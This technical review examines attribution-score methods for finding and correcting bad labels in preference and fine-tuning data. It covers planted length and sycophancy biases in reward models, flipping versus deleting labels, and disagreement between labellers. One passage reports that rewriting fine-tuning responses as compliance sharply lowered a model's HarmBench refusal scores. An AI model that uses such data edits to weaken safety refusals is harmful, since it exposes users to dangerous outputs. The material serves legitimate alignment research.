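Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues trained the reward models again on the original HH-RLHF labels. Four annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, then read the 100 pairs scored as most harmful and 100 random pairs. They chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair or declared a tie, without seeing the original labels and with the answers in random order.

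| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful (length) | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random (length) | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful (sycophancy) | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random (sycophancy) | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence in the paper. The difference in the length experiment (5.6 standard errors) is far too big to be chance, and the one in the sycophancy experiment (3.2) is very unlikely to be. Someone who reads the flagged pairs first would find 3.6 times as many wrong labels per pair in the length experiment and 1.7 times as many in the sycophancy experiment. In the length experiment, the winning answers in the flagged pairs were often long and factually wrong, while the losing ones were short and more accurate.

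There are a few reasons for caution. The top 100 are only 0.7% of the training pairs, and the error rate presumably falls further down the list. The two authors knew that the method looks for long winning answers, so when a pair had one very long answer, they may have been able to guess its label. The survey shows that influence beats random checking, which is a weak baseline, but it didn't compare influence with a simpler ranking, such as by the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected answer.

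"Wrong" here means that the annotators disagreed with the original labeller. Some of the 13 and 33 random pairs will be differences of taste.

### Flipping the labels and retraining

Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the most harmful pairs in the corrupted datasets and retrained. They flipped half as many pairs as they had planted, the same number, or one and a half times as many. For length, they measured accuracy separately on validation pairs where the shorter answer had won (2,629) and where the longer one had (3,492). For sycophancy, they separated pairs where the less sycophantic answer had won (171) from those where the more sycophantic one had (150). The last column below averages the two accuracies, weighted by the number of pairs.

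| Training data | Accuracy when the unbiased choice won | Accuracy when the other choice won | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: corrupted | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Length: 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Length: 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Length: 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Length: original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| Sycophancy: corrupted | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
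| Sycophancy: 2.09% flipped | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Sycophancy: 4.17% flipped | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Sycophancy: 6.26% flipped | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Sycophancy: original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

The paper emphasises the first column, where accuracy rises by 14 points for length and 16 for sycophancy, and describes the losses in the second column as relatively small. For length, that description is misleading because the second group has more pairs, so overall accuracy rises by only 2.2 points and stays below 50%.

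The model trained on the original labels picked the shorter answer in 58% of pairs, whether or not people had preferred it. After the largest round of flips, the model picked the shorter answer in 64% of the pairs where people had preferred it and 62% of the pairs where they had not. Flipping more labels strengthened the bias toward short answers, but the models' choices still barely depended on whether the shorter answer was better.

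Something may have gone wrong in the training or the evaluation. The longer answer usually wins in HH-RLHF, so it is unclear why a model trained on the original labels would favour the shorter one. Wu's DeBERTa model, about a hundredth of the size, got roughly 67% of HH-RLHF test pairs right. The detection scores for length came from the corrupted-data model in the same table. Those scores could still be valid, since detecting labels driven by length doesn't require a model that judges quality well, but the test would be worth repeating on a model that does.

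The sycophancy models learned something about quality, and their overall gain is 5.9 points, or 19 more correct answers out of 321. That gain would be well within chance on an unpaired test, but significant on a paired test if the two models disagreed on fewer than 94 pairs. It comes from a single training run at each level, and the middle level did worse than the smallest.

A more basic problem is that the gains in the first column were measured on the same pairs that Min and colleagues used for scoring, so some improvement was likely whether or not the flipped labels were wrong. They describe no separate test set. Accuracy on the pairs in the second column, which were not used for scoring, fell after every round of flips.

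The flips probably did not repair the data either. If about a quarter of the 984 pairs flipped in the middle length condition were planted errors, as the average precision suggests, then 246 flips restored original labels and the other 738 reversed them. Nearly 1,500 labels would then differ from the original dataset, up from 984 before the flips. Some of those reversals will have fixed real errors in the original dataset. Accuracy on concise pairs still rose above that of the model trained on the original labels, so a model can evidently score well on this test without being trained on better labels.

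### How much does flipping add to deletion?

The gradient formula for preference pairs gives a first-order comparison of deleting and correcting a pair. Deleting a pair with margin $m$ and direction $d$ changes the total gradient by $(1-\sigma(m))\,d$.

Flipping the label does the same and also adds the swapped pair's gradient, $\sigma(m)\,d$. The total change is

$$(1-\sigma(m))\,d + \sigma(m)\,d = d$$

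Deleting a pair and flipping its label both change the gradient along $d$. Because an influence score is linear in the gradient, deletion has $1-\sigma(m)$ of the predicted effect of flipping. The remaining $\sigma(m)$ comes from adding the pair back with its label swapped.

| Margin for the recorded label | Share achieved by deletion | Share added by the swapped label |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
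| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

At a margin of −2, the model already scores the rejected response higher, so deleting the pair removes a large gradient, and training on the swapped label would add only a small one.

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, derive the same relation for binary classification and use it to prove that relabelling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than discarding them. The proof holds to first order and assumes that each example acts independently. They also note that relabelling has the greatest advantage when the model confidently agrees with the recorded label, and they consider such examples very likely to be noisy or biased.

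That last step is risky for preference data. When the margin is +2, the labeller and the model favour the same answer, and the only evidence against the label is its predicted effect on a small validation set. The model may have memorised a wrong label, in which case flipping it is right. But the pair may also be like pair B in the two-feature example, which had a harmful score and a correct label. Flipping it would teach the model that the worse answer is better. The predicted benefit of flipping is therefore largest where the evidence for it is weakest. When the model favours the other answer and the score is also harmful, deleting the pair already gives most of the benefit.

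The shares describe a small change to a trained model. A reward model retrained from scratch starts with margins near zero, where deleting a pair has only half the effect of flipping its label. If training stops early, flipping could therefore help or hurt more than the final margins suggest.

### How reliable must a flag be before flipping?

Kong and colleagues' theorem takes the scores as given and counts validation loss. A developer who cares about having correct labels can do a simpler calculation. Take 10,000 pairs with 25% wrong labels, and a filter that flags 1,000 of them:

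| Flagged labels that are wrong | Wrong labels left after deleting | Wrong labels left after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.3% | 27.0% |
| 55% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| 90% | 17.8% | 17.0% |

Deletion helps as long as the flagged pairs are mislabeled more often than average. Flipping helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, because otherwise it introduces more errors than it corrects. Flipping leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than deletion only if the flipped labels are more accurate than the unflagged ones. In this example, that requires about 81% of the flags to be right.

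The error rates in Min and colleagues' human check fall between those thresholds. Excluding ties, 55% of the most harmful pairs for length and 60% for sycophancy had wrong labels. Flipping all 100 pairs in the length list would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong. Flipping pairs further down the ranking would probably have introduced more errors than it fixed.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared deleting flagged pairs with flipping their labels. They flagged pairs using language model judges, reward models and a measure of how much the prompt helps to predict the answer, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data. A separate reward model graded the trained models' answers. Across five ways of flagging pairs and four datasets, deletion had the higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. Deletion beat training on the uncleaned data in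 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only 3.

None of those flags came from influence scores, but the reasons Yeh and Li give would also apply to flags that did. They read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request to write product descriptions with no product data supplied. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so neither ordering is worth learning. Some of the flagged labels were already correct, so flipping them made them wrong.

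Flipping labels did as well as deleting pairs under only one flagging rule, which required all six reward models in a committee to reject the label. Under that rule, each treatment won on two of the four datasets. When a simple majority was enough to flag a label, deletion won on all four. Unanimous flags should be right more often, which could explain the difference, but four datasets are too few to be sure.

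More recent methods try to limit the damage by correcting labels selectively. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps full weight on pairs whose labels match the model's ranking and adjusts only the rest. Its theory also shows that when each pair has one label, no method can identify flips unless the true margin is large, on a scale that grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. This makes sense under the Bradley–Terry model, where an honest labeller picks the weaker answer with a probability of roughly $e^{-m}$ at a large margin $m$. Among $n$ pairs, such choices become rare only when $m$ exceeds $\log n$, and below that a flipped label can't be distinguished from an honest one.

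*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training the probability that each label is flipped. With 20% of labels deliberately flipped, its AUC for finding them was 0.731. The estimated probability averaged 0.47 for the flipped labels and 0.20 for the unmodified ones, so reversing every label above 0.5 would probably have left many of the flipped labels uncorrected. When the probabilities are that close to one half, reducing a label's weight is safer than reversing it.

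For a small number of pairs, asking a person is better than automatically deleting or correcting them all. A second labeller who reads the 100 most harmful pairs can correct the 47 wrong labels, keep the 38 right ones and drop the 15 ties.

### Rewriting the answers

Deleting and flipping both leave a pair's text unchanged. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when the text changes too. They studied supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate one response per prompt, so their examples are not preference pairs. They wanted to influence abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

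They took four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and a dataset of 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to score each example by its effect on 300 questions where the model should abstain, then selected the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful. For each group, they retrained the model with those examples deleted, given double weight, or rewritten. They rewrote the examples by replacing the responses with one of 80 stock refusals to strengthen abstention, or with stock phrases of compliance to weaken it. They kept the training data in the same order in every run.

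Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that varied between models and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Neither changing the weight nor selecting half or twice as many examples produced a consistent pattern. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Lee, Rosser and colleagues, 2026) also found that deleting fine-tuning examples chosen by attribution often did worse than deleting random ones.

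Rewriting the same examples worked much better. OLMo2-7B originally abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting 1,600 random responses as refusals raised this to 50.2%, compared with 59.7% for the most helpful examples and 63.3% for the most harmful. The effect grew with the number of rewritten examples. Some of the extra refusals were mistakes, as the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% and 68%, respectively. On the smallest model, examples chosen by influence gave larger and longer-lasting effects than those chosen by gradient similarity, training loss or several other scores.

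The pattern was similar for refusing dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a test of harmful prompts, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 with the original data and 0.825 whether the researchers deleted the supposedly helpful examples or the supposedly harmful ones. Replacing the responses with compliance lowered the score to 0.416 and 0.584 for the two groups, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Rewriting the responses towards refusal made the model also turn away many more harmless requests.

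Rewriting examples as refusals worked at both ends of the ranking, and ignoring the sign of the score when selecting them made little difference to how well it worked. This suggests the scores are good at finding examples relevant to a behaviour but much less reliable at showing whether each one helps or harms. That is a problem for a label filter, which depends on the sign.

The result doesn't support flipping preference labels. Rewriting a response can change its gradient completely, so an example that had almost nothing to do with abstention can come to teach it directly. Flipping a label only reverses the direction $d$ that the pair already had, and at a margin of −2, deleting the pair has 88% of the effect of flipping it. A closer equivalent to rewriting would be to replace one of the two answers, for example by writing a good response to a prompt whose answers were both poor. That would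 also deal with the pairs Yeh and Li found for which no label is right.

### Correcting the labeller

Pooling scores can reveal a consistent bias even when the scores are too noisy to show whether an individual label is wrong. Min and colleagues tested this with two simulated labellers on HelpSteer2, where people had rated each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, labelled 432 pairs using a weighted combination of the four ratings that penalised verbosity. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs using different weights, which rewarded verbosity. They agreed on about 73% of Bob's pairs.

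The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored his pairs against Alice's. They split the pairs at the median score into a more helpful half and a more harmful half, then fitted a linear classifier to find the combination of the four ratings that best separated them. They used the classifier's weights as Bob's new strategy. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on his new labels rose by 2.2%. The two distance-based baselines made Bob's labels worse.

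Half of Bob's pairs were classed as harmful, although only about a quarter of his labels differed from Alice's, so many pairs must have been misclassified. With thousands of pairs and only four weights to estimate, those errors largely averaged out. Unlike the simulated labellers, real ones don't apply a fixed formula and may disagree about how correct or verbose an answer is. But a developer who knows who labelled each pair could average the scores by labeller or by type of answer, and use the result to clarify the guidelines before collecting the next batch.

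## Does a pair's value depend on the model and the validation set?

Attribution scores always differ somewhat between models, because a pair's gradient is near zero in a model that has already learned the pair but can be large in a model that still ranks it wrongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that the scores differ enough that data should be selected separately for each model.

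Their experiments use DPO, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to an implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a frozen reference copy. The gradient of a pair has the same form as in a reward model.

### Why did the middle third do best?

Zhang and colleagues first ran a small experiment on UltraFeedback with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored every training pair, split the pairs into thirds by score, and continued training from that checkpoint on each third separately.

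As expected, the bottom third raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero. With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew. Surprisingly, with the top third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing.

Loss and average margin can rise together if the margins spread out. Suppose two test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If more training moves the margins to 3 and −1, the average margin doubles to 1, but the average loss rises to 0.68 because the loss on the pair the model now gets wrong rises more than the loss on the other pair falls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top third makes the model overfit to a narrow group of pairs.

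They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which rejects both ends of the ranking:

$$\text{TIF}_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_{low} < G_k < \delta_{high} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $G_k$ is gradient similarity. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues start from the full influence formula and replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they define influence directly as a dot product. The overfitting may not occur with scores that include curvature, because training on the top third of pairs by dot product probably pushes the model too far along shared directions, and the inverse Hessian shrinks those directions.

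Zhang and colleagues blame the overfitting on subjective labels, which make the validation gradient an imperfect guide to real preferences. That doesn't explain the result of the probe, where the validation and test pairs came from the same dataset and had the same kind of GPT-4 labels. A simpler explanation is that gradient similarity predicts only the effect of a small step. The test loss fell at first, as the score predicts, and rose only with further training. The middle third also includes many pairs that the model has already learned, as the paper notes. Their gradients are small, so training on them changes the model less and is less likely to make it overfit.

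The paper's appendix also gives a mathematical argument that the middle of the ranking is safer, because noise in the validation labels lowers the correlation between measured and true scores and so makes both ends less reliable. That conclusion doesn't follow, because noise can push a pair out of the middle in either direction. If both scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8, about 72% of the pairs in the measured top third belong there, compared with about 50% in the middle third.

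### Replacing gradients with forward passes

Computing gradients for every pair is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use two substitutes that need only the model's outputs. The first, the loss difference (LossDiff), compares a pair's loss before and after the model trains on the validation set:

$$\text{LossDiff}_k = L_k(\theta) - L_k(\theta_{val})$$

If that training were a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, then $\theta_{val} = \theta - \eta\, g_{val}$, and the pair's loss would fall by about $\eta\, g_{val}^\top g_k$, which is gradient similarity times a constant. In practice the model trains on the validation set for many steps, but the authors argue that DPO keeps both models close enough to the reference model for the approximation to be reasonable.

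The second substitute is the implicit reward margin (IRM), the pair's margin under DPO's implicit reward. It uses no validation set. Early in training, the margin and the score both tend to be positive for a label that fits the general pattern and negative for one that goes against it.

LossDiff's correlation with gradient similarity was 0.77 on the small Qwen model. IRM's reached 0.67 on the small Llama model but had fallen to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. The model had probably memorised many of the labels that go against the pattern, giving them positive margins too.

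The combined filter, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range on both scores. When LossDiff-IRM and gradient similarity were each used to select pairs after one or two epochs, the larger selection contained 70 to 78% of the pairs in the smaller one. Much of this overlap could arise by chance, because two random selections that each kept 64% of the data would share 64% of their pairs on average.

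### Did the selected pairs train better models?

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. They trained five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using both DPO and SLiC, a similar method that stops training on a pair once its margin reaches 1. They trained each model for one epoch, used it to score the pairs, then trained it again on the 52 to 64% of pairs they selected.

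They measured success by win rate, which is how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training. A tie counted as half a win. The results for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO were:

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback test prompts | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
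| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 80.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% | 76.9% |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

On a fourth benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 81.4% with all the pairs to 88.4% with LossDiff-IRM. The average gain over the four benchmarks was 8.8 points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 11.42%.

LossDiff-IRM beat training on the full dataset in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models, two training methods and four benchmarks. It lost to another filter only twice, both times to the reward-model filter on Qwen3-8B-Base with SLiC. The 40 comparisons come from only ten pairs of trained models, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

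The size of the gain is less certain. When the authors added the validation pairs to Llama's training data, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 78.4% to 73.2%, although the extra pairs came from the same source. If results can move by five points for no obvious reason, a lead of one to three points over reward-model filtering is weak evidence of a real difference for any one model. The authors also tuned the cut-offs, and they show the effect of different cut-offs on the same benchmarks used in the final comparison. If they also chose the cut-offs on those benchmarks, part of the lead comes from picking the best of several runs.

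The discarded pairs look worse than average. Llama won 61.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when trained on only the discarded pairs, of which there were about 17,600. It won 73.3% when trained on the 12,227 validation pairs, a smaller but representative sample of the same dataset.

The filter cuts equally from both ends of the ranking, so it isn't clear which end was responsible. LossDiff alone kept the middle 80% for Llama, so even the main filter was much milder than the probe's split into thirds. The main filter's success doesn't show that the highest-scoring pairs are bad. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the top 30% by gradient similarity, their reward model's accuracy fell to chance.

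None of these experiments measured the pairwise accuracy of a reward model. They show which training pairs, labeled by one language model, lead to answers that another language model, acting as judge, prefers. The judge might share GPT-4's preferences, including a preference for longer answers. The paper describes the win rate as length-controlled, but the controls it reports are an instruction to the judge to ignore length and a cap of 512 tokens per answer.

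### Does each model need its own selection?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to think that data quality depends on the model. LossDiff-IRM usually beat filters that choose the same pairs for every model. The pairs it selected also overlapped less between model families than within a family such as Pythia.

Neither result shows that a pair can help one model and harm another. LossDiff-IRM might perform better because it is a better filter, and two selections can differ because the scores are noisy. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two runs of the same model with different random seeds. If that overlap were no higher than the overlap between Llama and Qwen, changing the model would hardly affect which pairs are selected, beyond the variation between seeds.

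A more direct test would be to train Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on those selected for Llama. If each model did clearly better with its own selection, developers would have to rescore their data for every new model. The formulas make some dependence on the model inevitable, but a plainly wrong label should harm most competent models. Scores are more likely to differ on pairs that one model has already learned and another has not.

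### How much noise can the validation set contain?

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the labels on 10 to 40% of the validation pairs and repeated the selection. With 40% swapped, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% it reached with all the training data. Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 71.5% to 68.4%, also above the 63.9% it reached with all the data.

This is surprising, because swaps damage the validation gradient more than their number suggests. For a validation pair with weight $w$ (the probability that the model gives to the opposite label), swapping the label reverses the direction and changes the weight to $1-w$. If a share $s$ of the labels are swapped, the average weight along the original direction is

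$$(1-s)\,w - s\,(1-w) = w - s$$

When 40% of the labels are swapped, this is negative for every pair where the model gives the correct label a probability above 60%, so those pairs push the validation gradient in the wrong direction.

The filter can tolerate this because it keeps the middle of the ranking. If every score changed sign, the ranking would reverse, but a filter that cut equally from both ends would keep the same pairs. IRM doesn't depend on the validation labels. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much noise an ordinary filter could tolerate, since one that removes only the lowest-scoring pairs would remove the best pairs if the signs were reversed.

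It also suggests another explanation for the main result. If the gain hardly depends on the direction of the validation set's gradient, some of it may come from removing pairs with unusually large gradients in either direction.

### Changing the validation pairs

The direction of the validation set matters a great deal when the aim is to find a particular error. Min and colleagues showed this by changing the validation set in their search for planted length bias:

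| Validation set | AUC |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF pairs in which the shorter answer won | 0.800 |
| HH-RLHF pairs in which the longer answer won | 0.202 |
| HelpSteer2 pairs in which the shorter answer won | 0.620 |

The AUC was 0.800 when the winning answers were short and 0.202 when they were long, which is almost exactly the reverse. People had judged the winning answer more helpful in both HH-RLHF sets, so a score that tracked helpfulness should have found the planted errors with either one. The reversal means the score was measuring length and almost nothing else, which fits the reward model's poor accuracy in that experiment. Combining the two sets still found some of the planted errors, though fewer than the short winners alone.

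The HelpSteer2 result shows that even the right kind of validation pair works poorly if it comes from the wrong source. HelpSteer2's prompts range from single keywords to complex instructions, and a newer model wrote the answers. Validating with these pairs gave an AUC of 0.620, barely better than the 0.616 that Min and colleagues got from the model's confidence in each label, a method that needs no validation set. The set's small size, 145 pairs, was probably not the problem, because performance with HH-RLHF validation pairs levelled off at about 50 pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy.

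Those small numbers are encouraging for anyone who has to pay experts to label a trusted set, but they probably apply only to errors with a common direction. If every validation pair favors shorter answers, 50 gradients are enough to average out the pairs' other differences. A mixed set meant to represent good answers in general has no shared direction, so it may need many more pairs. A developer who builds a set to expose one bias also has to know about that bias beforehand.

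### Whose preferences does the trusted set encode?

A trusted set also reflects the tastes of its labellers. The formula for swapped labels applies to a minority with different tastes if $s$ is now the share of validation labellers who prefer the less popular answer. Suppose 70% of the people who label the training data prefer a short answer to a certain kind of question, and 30% prefer a long one. If the reward model has learned these proportions and the validation labellers are split the same way, $w$ and $s$ are both 0.3, so the gradient is zero and the score favours neither side.

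Now suppose experts label the validation set and only 10% of them prefer the long answer. The average weight becomes 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in favour of short answers, so every training pair in which a long answer won gets a negative score. These pairs also have larger gradients, because the model gives their labels a probability of only 30%, so they will be among the first that a filter removes. If it removes them all, the reward model learns that everyone prefers short answers, even though 30% of people prefer long ones.

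Min and colleagues unintentionally showed with their simulated labellers that a pair's value depends on the validation set. Bob's labels consistently followed his own rule, and they counted as harmful only because Alice, who supplied the validation set, valued different things. The researchers called Alice the expert, but the calculation would have worked equally well with the roles reversed.

Real groups of labellers may differ in the same way. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. In 2,885 cases, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those cases.

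But random mistakes could produce a similar figure. If every labeller independently chose the wrong answer 18% of the time and nobody declared a tie, about 9% of such cases would have opposite winners. Jha's other result is better evidence of a real difference between the groups. Three language model judges each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who uses a language model to label the trusted set may therefore get labels closer to the crowdworkers' preferences than to the experts'.

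### Is disagreement noise?

The argument against filtering is that most disagreement between labellers may not be error. *Diverging Preferences* found disagreement in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and more than 75% of the cases involved style or an unclear prompt. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites these findings to warn that treating all disagreement as error would reduce the variety of human values in a dataset. But *Diverging Preferences* inferred the causes from the pairs, without questioning the labellers. Two people may disagree about a long answer because their tastes differ or because one of them didn't finish reading it.

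Evidence from hate-speech labels makes carelessness look like a less likely cause of disagreement between annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their choice. The highlighted words overlapped about as much when annotators chose different labels (0.586 on average) as when they agreed (0.568). Annotators who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but applied different thresholds for hate speech. Judging two chat answers involves more than applying a threshold, so the result may not carry over to preference data.

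Preference data also contains real noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The researchers searched for large differences, so the list shows that they occur but not how often. The ratings come from PRISM, a collection of conversations with people in many countries that is unrelated to the data-selection method of the same name.

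In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to test the value of unusual labels. They took a public reward model as a stand-in for mainstream opinion and fine-tuned it separately for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They then tested each version on different people from the same country. Before fine-tuning, the model's average accuracy was 58.6%.

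| Country's training pairs | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on pairs with distinctive local preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All pairs, with less weight on those that contradict the public model | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only pairs that contradict the public model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only those pairs, with less weight on the strongest contradictions | 62.7% | 40.6% |

The method in the second row is the closest to a noise filter, since it reduces the influence of labels that contradict the public model. Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but accuracy on the local preferences fell by nine. The contradicting labels must have contained information that helped predict other people's choices, which random errors would not. That information need not be cultural, because the public model also makes ordinary mistakes that any new human data would correct.

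The third row is not a strong argument for filtering, because training only on pairs that contradict a model teaches it to reverse its rankings, whether the labels are errors or sincere preferences. A complete reversal would have scored about 41% on all the test pairs, and 46.9% is partway to that score. The last row supports filtering better, because reducing the weight of the strongest contradictions restored the overall accuracy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the more strongly a label contradicts the mainstream model, the more likely it is to be an error.

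Whether to remove a minority's pairs also depends on what the dataset is for. If a developer wants a model to refuse certain dangerous requests, a label that rewards compliance is noise by definition, even if the labeller was sincere. Benchmark makers also want clear answers, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree. Questions of style have no such policy to settle them, so deleting the minority's pairs makes the reward model predict more agreement than the annotators showed.

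*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only labels that contradict themselves, such as when the annotator rated the chosen answer "normal" and the rejected one "good", and models the remaining disagreement. This cautious filter misses any wrong label that is consistent with the annotator's own ratings.

A reward model's margins don't show which pairs are disputed. In *Diverging Preferences*, small margins identified disputed pairs slightly less well than guessing, with AUCs of 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets. Models that predict a range of rewards for each answer reached 0.62 and 0.65, but they still miss many disputed pairs.

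Attribution scores could help separate wrong labels from disagreements if a developer knows which group each validation labeller belongs to. The developer could score each training pair separately against the experts, the crowdworkers or the labellers from each country, instead of averaging everyone's validation gradients. A pair that scores as harmful for every group is probably mislabelled, or at least safe to remove. A pair that is harmful for one group and helpful for another is more likely to be a disagreement. Scoring by group adds little computation because the training gradients, which take most of the compute, are the same for every group.

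## How well do attribution scores predict the effect of retraining?

An attribution score predicts how the loss would change if the model were retrained without a given preference pair. The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which removes the pair, retrains the model, and compares the actual change in loss with the score. Chance differences between runs usually hide the effect of a single pair, so researchers mostly run this test on small models.

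The linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced in *TRAK*, tests many examples at once by retraining on random subsets of the training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), for example, uses 50 subsets, each containing half the data. The predicted result for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results across the subsets, averaged over test items. A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order.

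The LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't change if every score is too large by the same factor. It also tests milder changes than a filter makes. If 850 of 8,500 pairs are harmful, a random half of the data will nearly always contain between 400 and 450 of them, whereas a filter is meant to remove all 850. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also points out that subsets can interact in different ways while the individual scores, and therefore the predicted sums, stay the same.

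Planted-example tests, such as searching for flipped labels, avoid retraining on many subsets. But they assume that the planted examples are the influential ones, and a score can pass by matching their wording. Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining is closer to what a filter does, but random deletion is an easy baseline to beat. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, even scores from an untrained network beat it.

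### A different question from retraining

Influence scores for neural networks often predict the effect of leave-one-out retraining poorly, so earlier researchers called them "fragile". Bae and colleagues answered that the scores closely match a narrower effect, that of a small change near the current model. They named this effect the proximal Bregman response function.

They also argue that part of the mismatch is a reason to doubt retraining as a standard. If training stopped early, continuing it without one example changes the model mainly because of the extra training, not the missing example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should separate the effect they want to measure from the method they use to approximate it.

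A developer who filters a dataset then retrains the model, so the mismatch between attribution scores and the effect of retraining still matters in practice. It may be smaller for reward models than for networks that start from random weights, because each new run starts from the same pretrained language model.

### How much do the scores depend on the seed?

Two runs on the same data give different models if the initial weights or the order of the data differ. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how this distorts the LDS. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. If a researcher averages $R$ runs per subset, the measured correlation is

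$$\rho_{measured} = \frac{\rho_{true}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a small image classifier, so even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. The median was much lower for two language models, at 0.19 for BERT on question-and-answer data and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Perfect scores would reach 0.92 and 0.85 on these with single runs, so noise from retraining does little to explain a very low LDS on models like these. Vary and colleagues correct the distortion by training on each subset at least twice and subtracting the estimated variance between runs. This reproduced the usual five-run LDS with a half to a fifth as many retrainings.

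The attribution scores also vary between runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images from one class. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent sets of influential examples when the data order changed.

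Some of that variation may be accurate, since the first image of a class could change the network more in that run. But a developer will retrain on the filtered data in a new order and needs to know an example's usual effect. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. They estimate this from a single run by comparing gradient similarities for batches with and without the example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, likewise try to predict the whole distribution of results over training runs. They show that influence functions arise from this approach without the assumption that the loss is convex.

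Ranking examples by their average effect can also be a mistake. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose deletion always raises accuracy by 0.1 points and another whose deletion raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but deleting the first is better for a developer who trains once, while deleting the second is better for one who trains many models and keeps the best.

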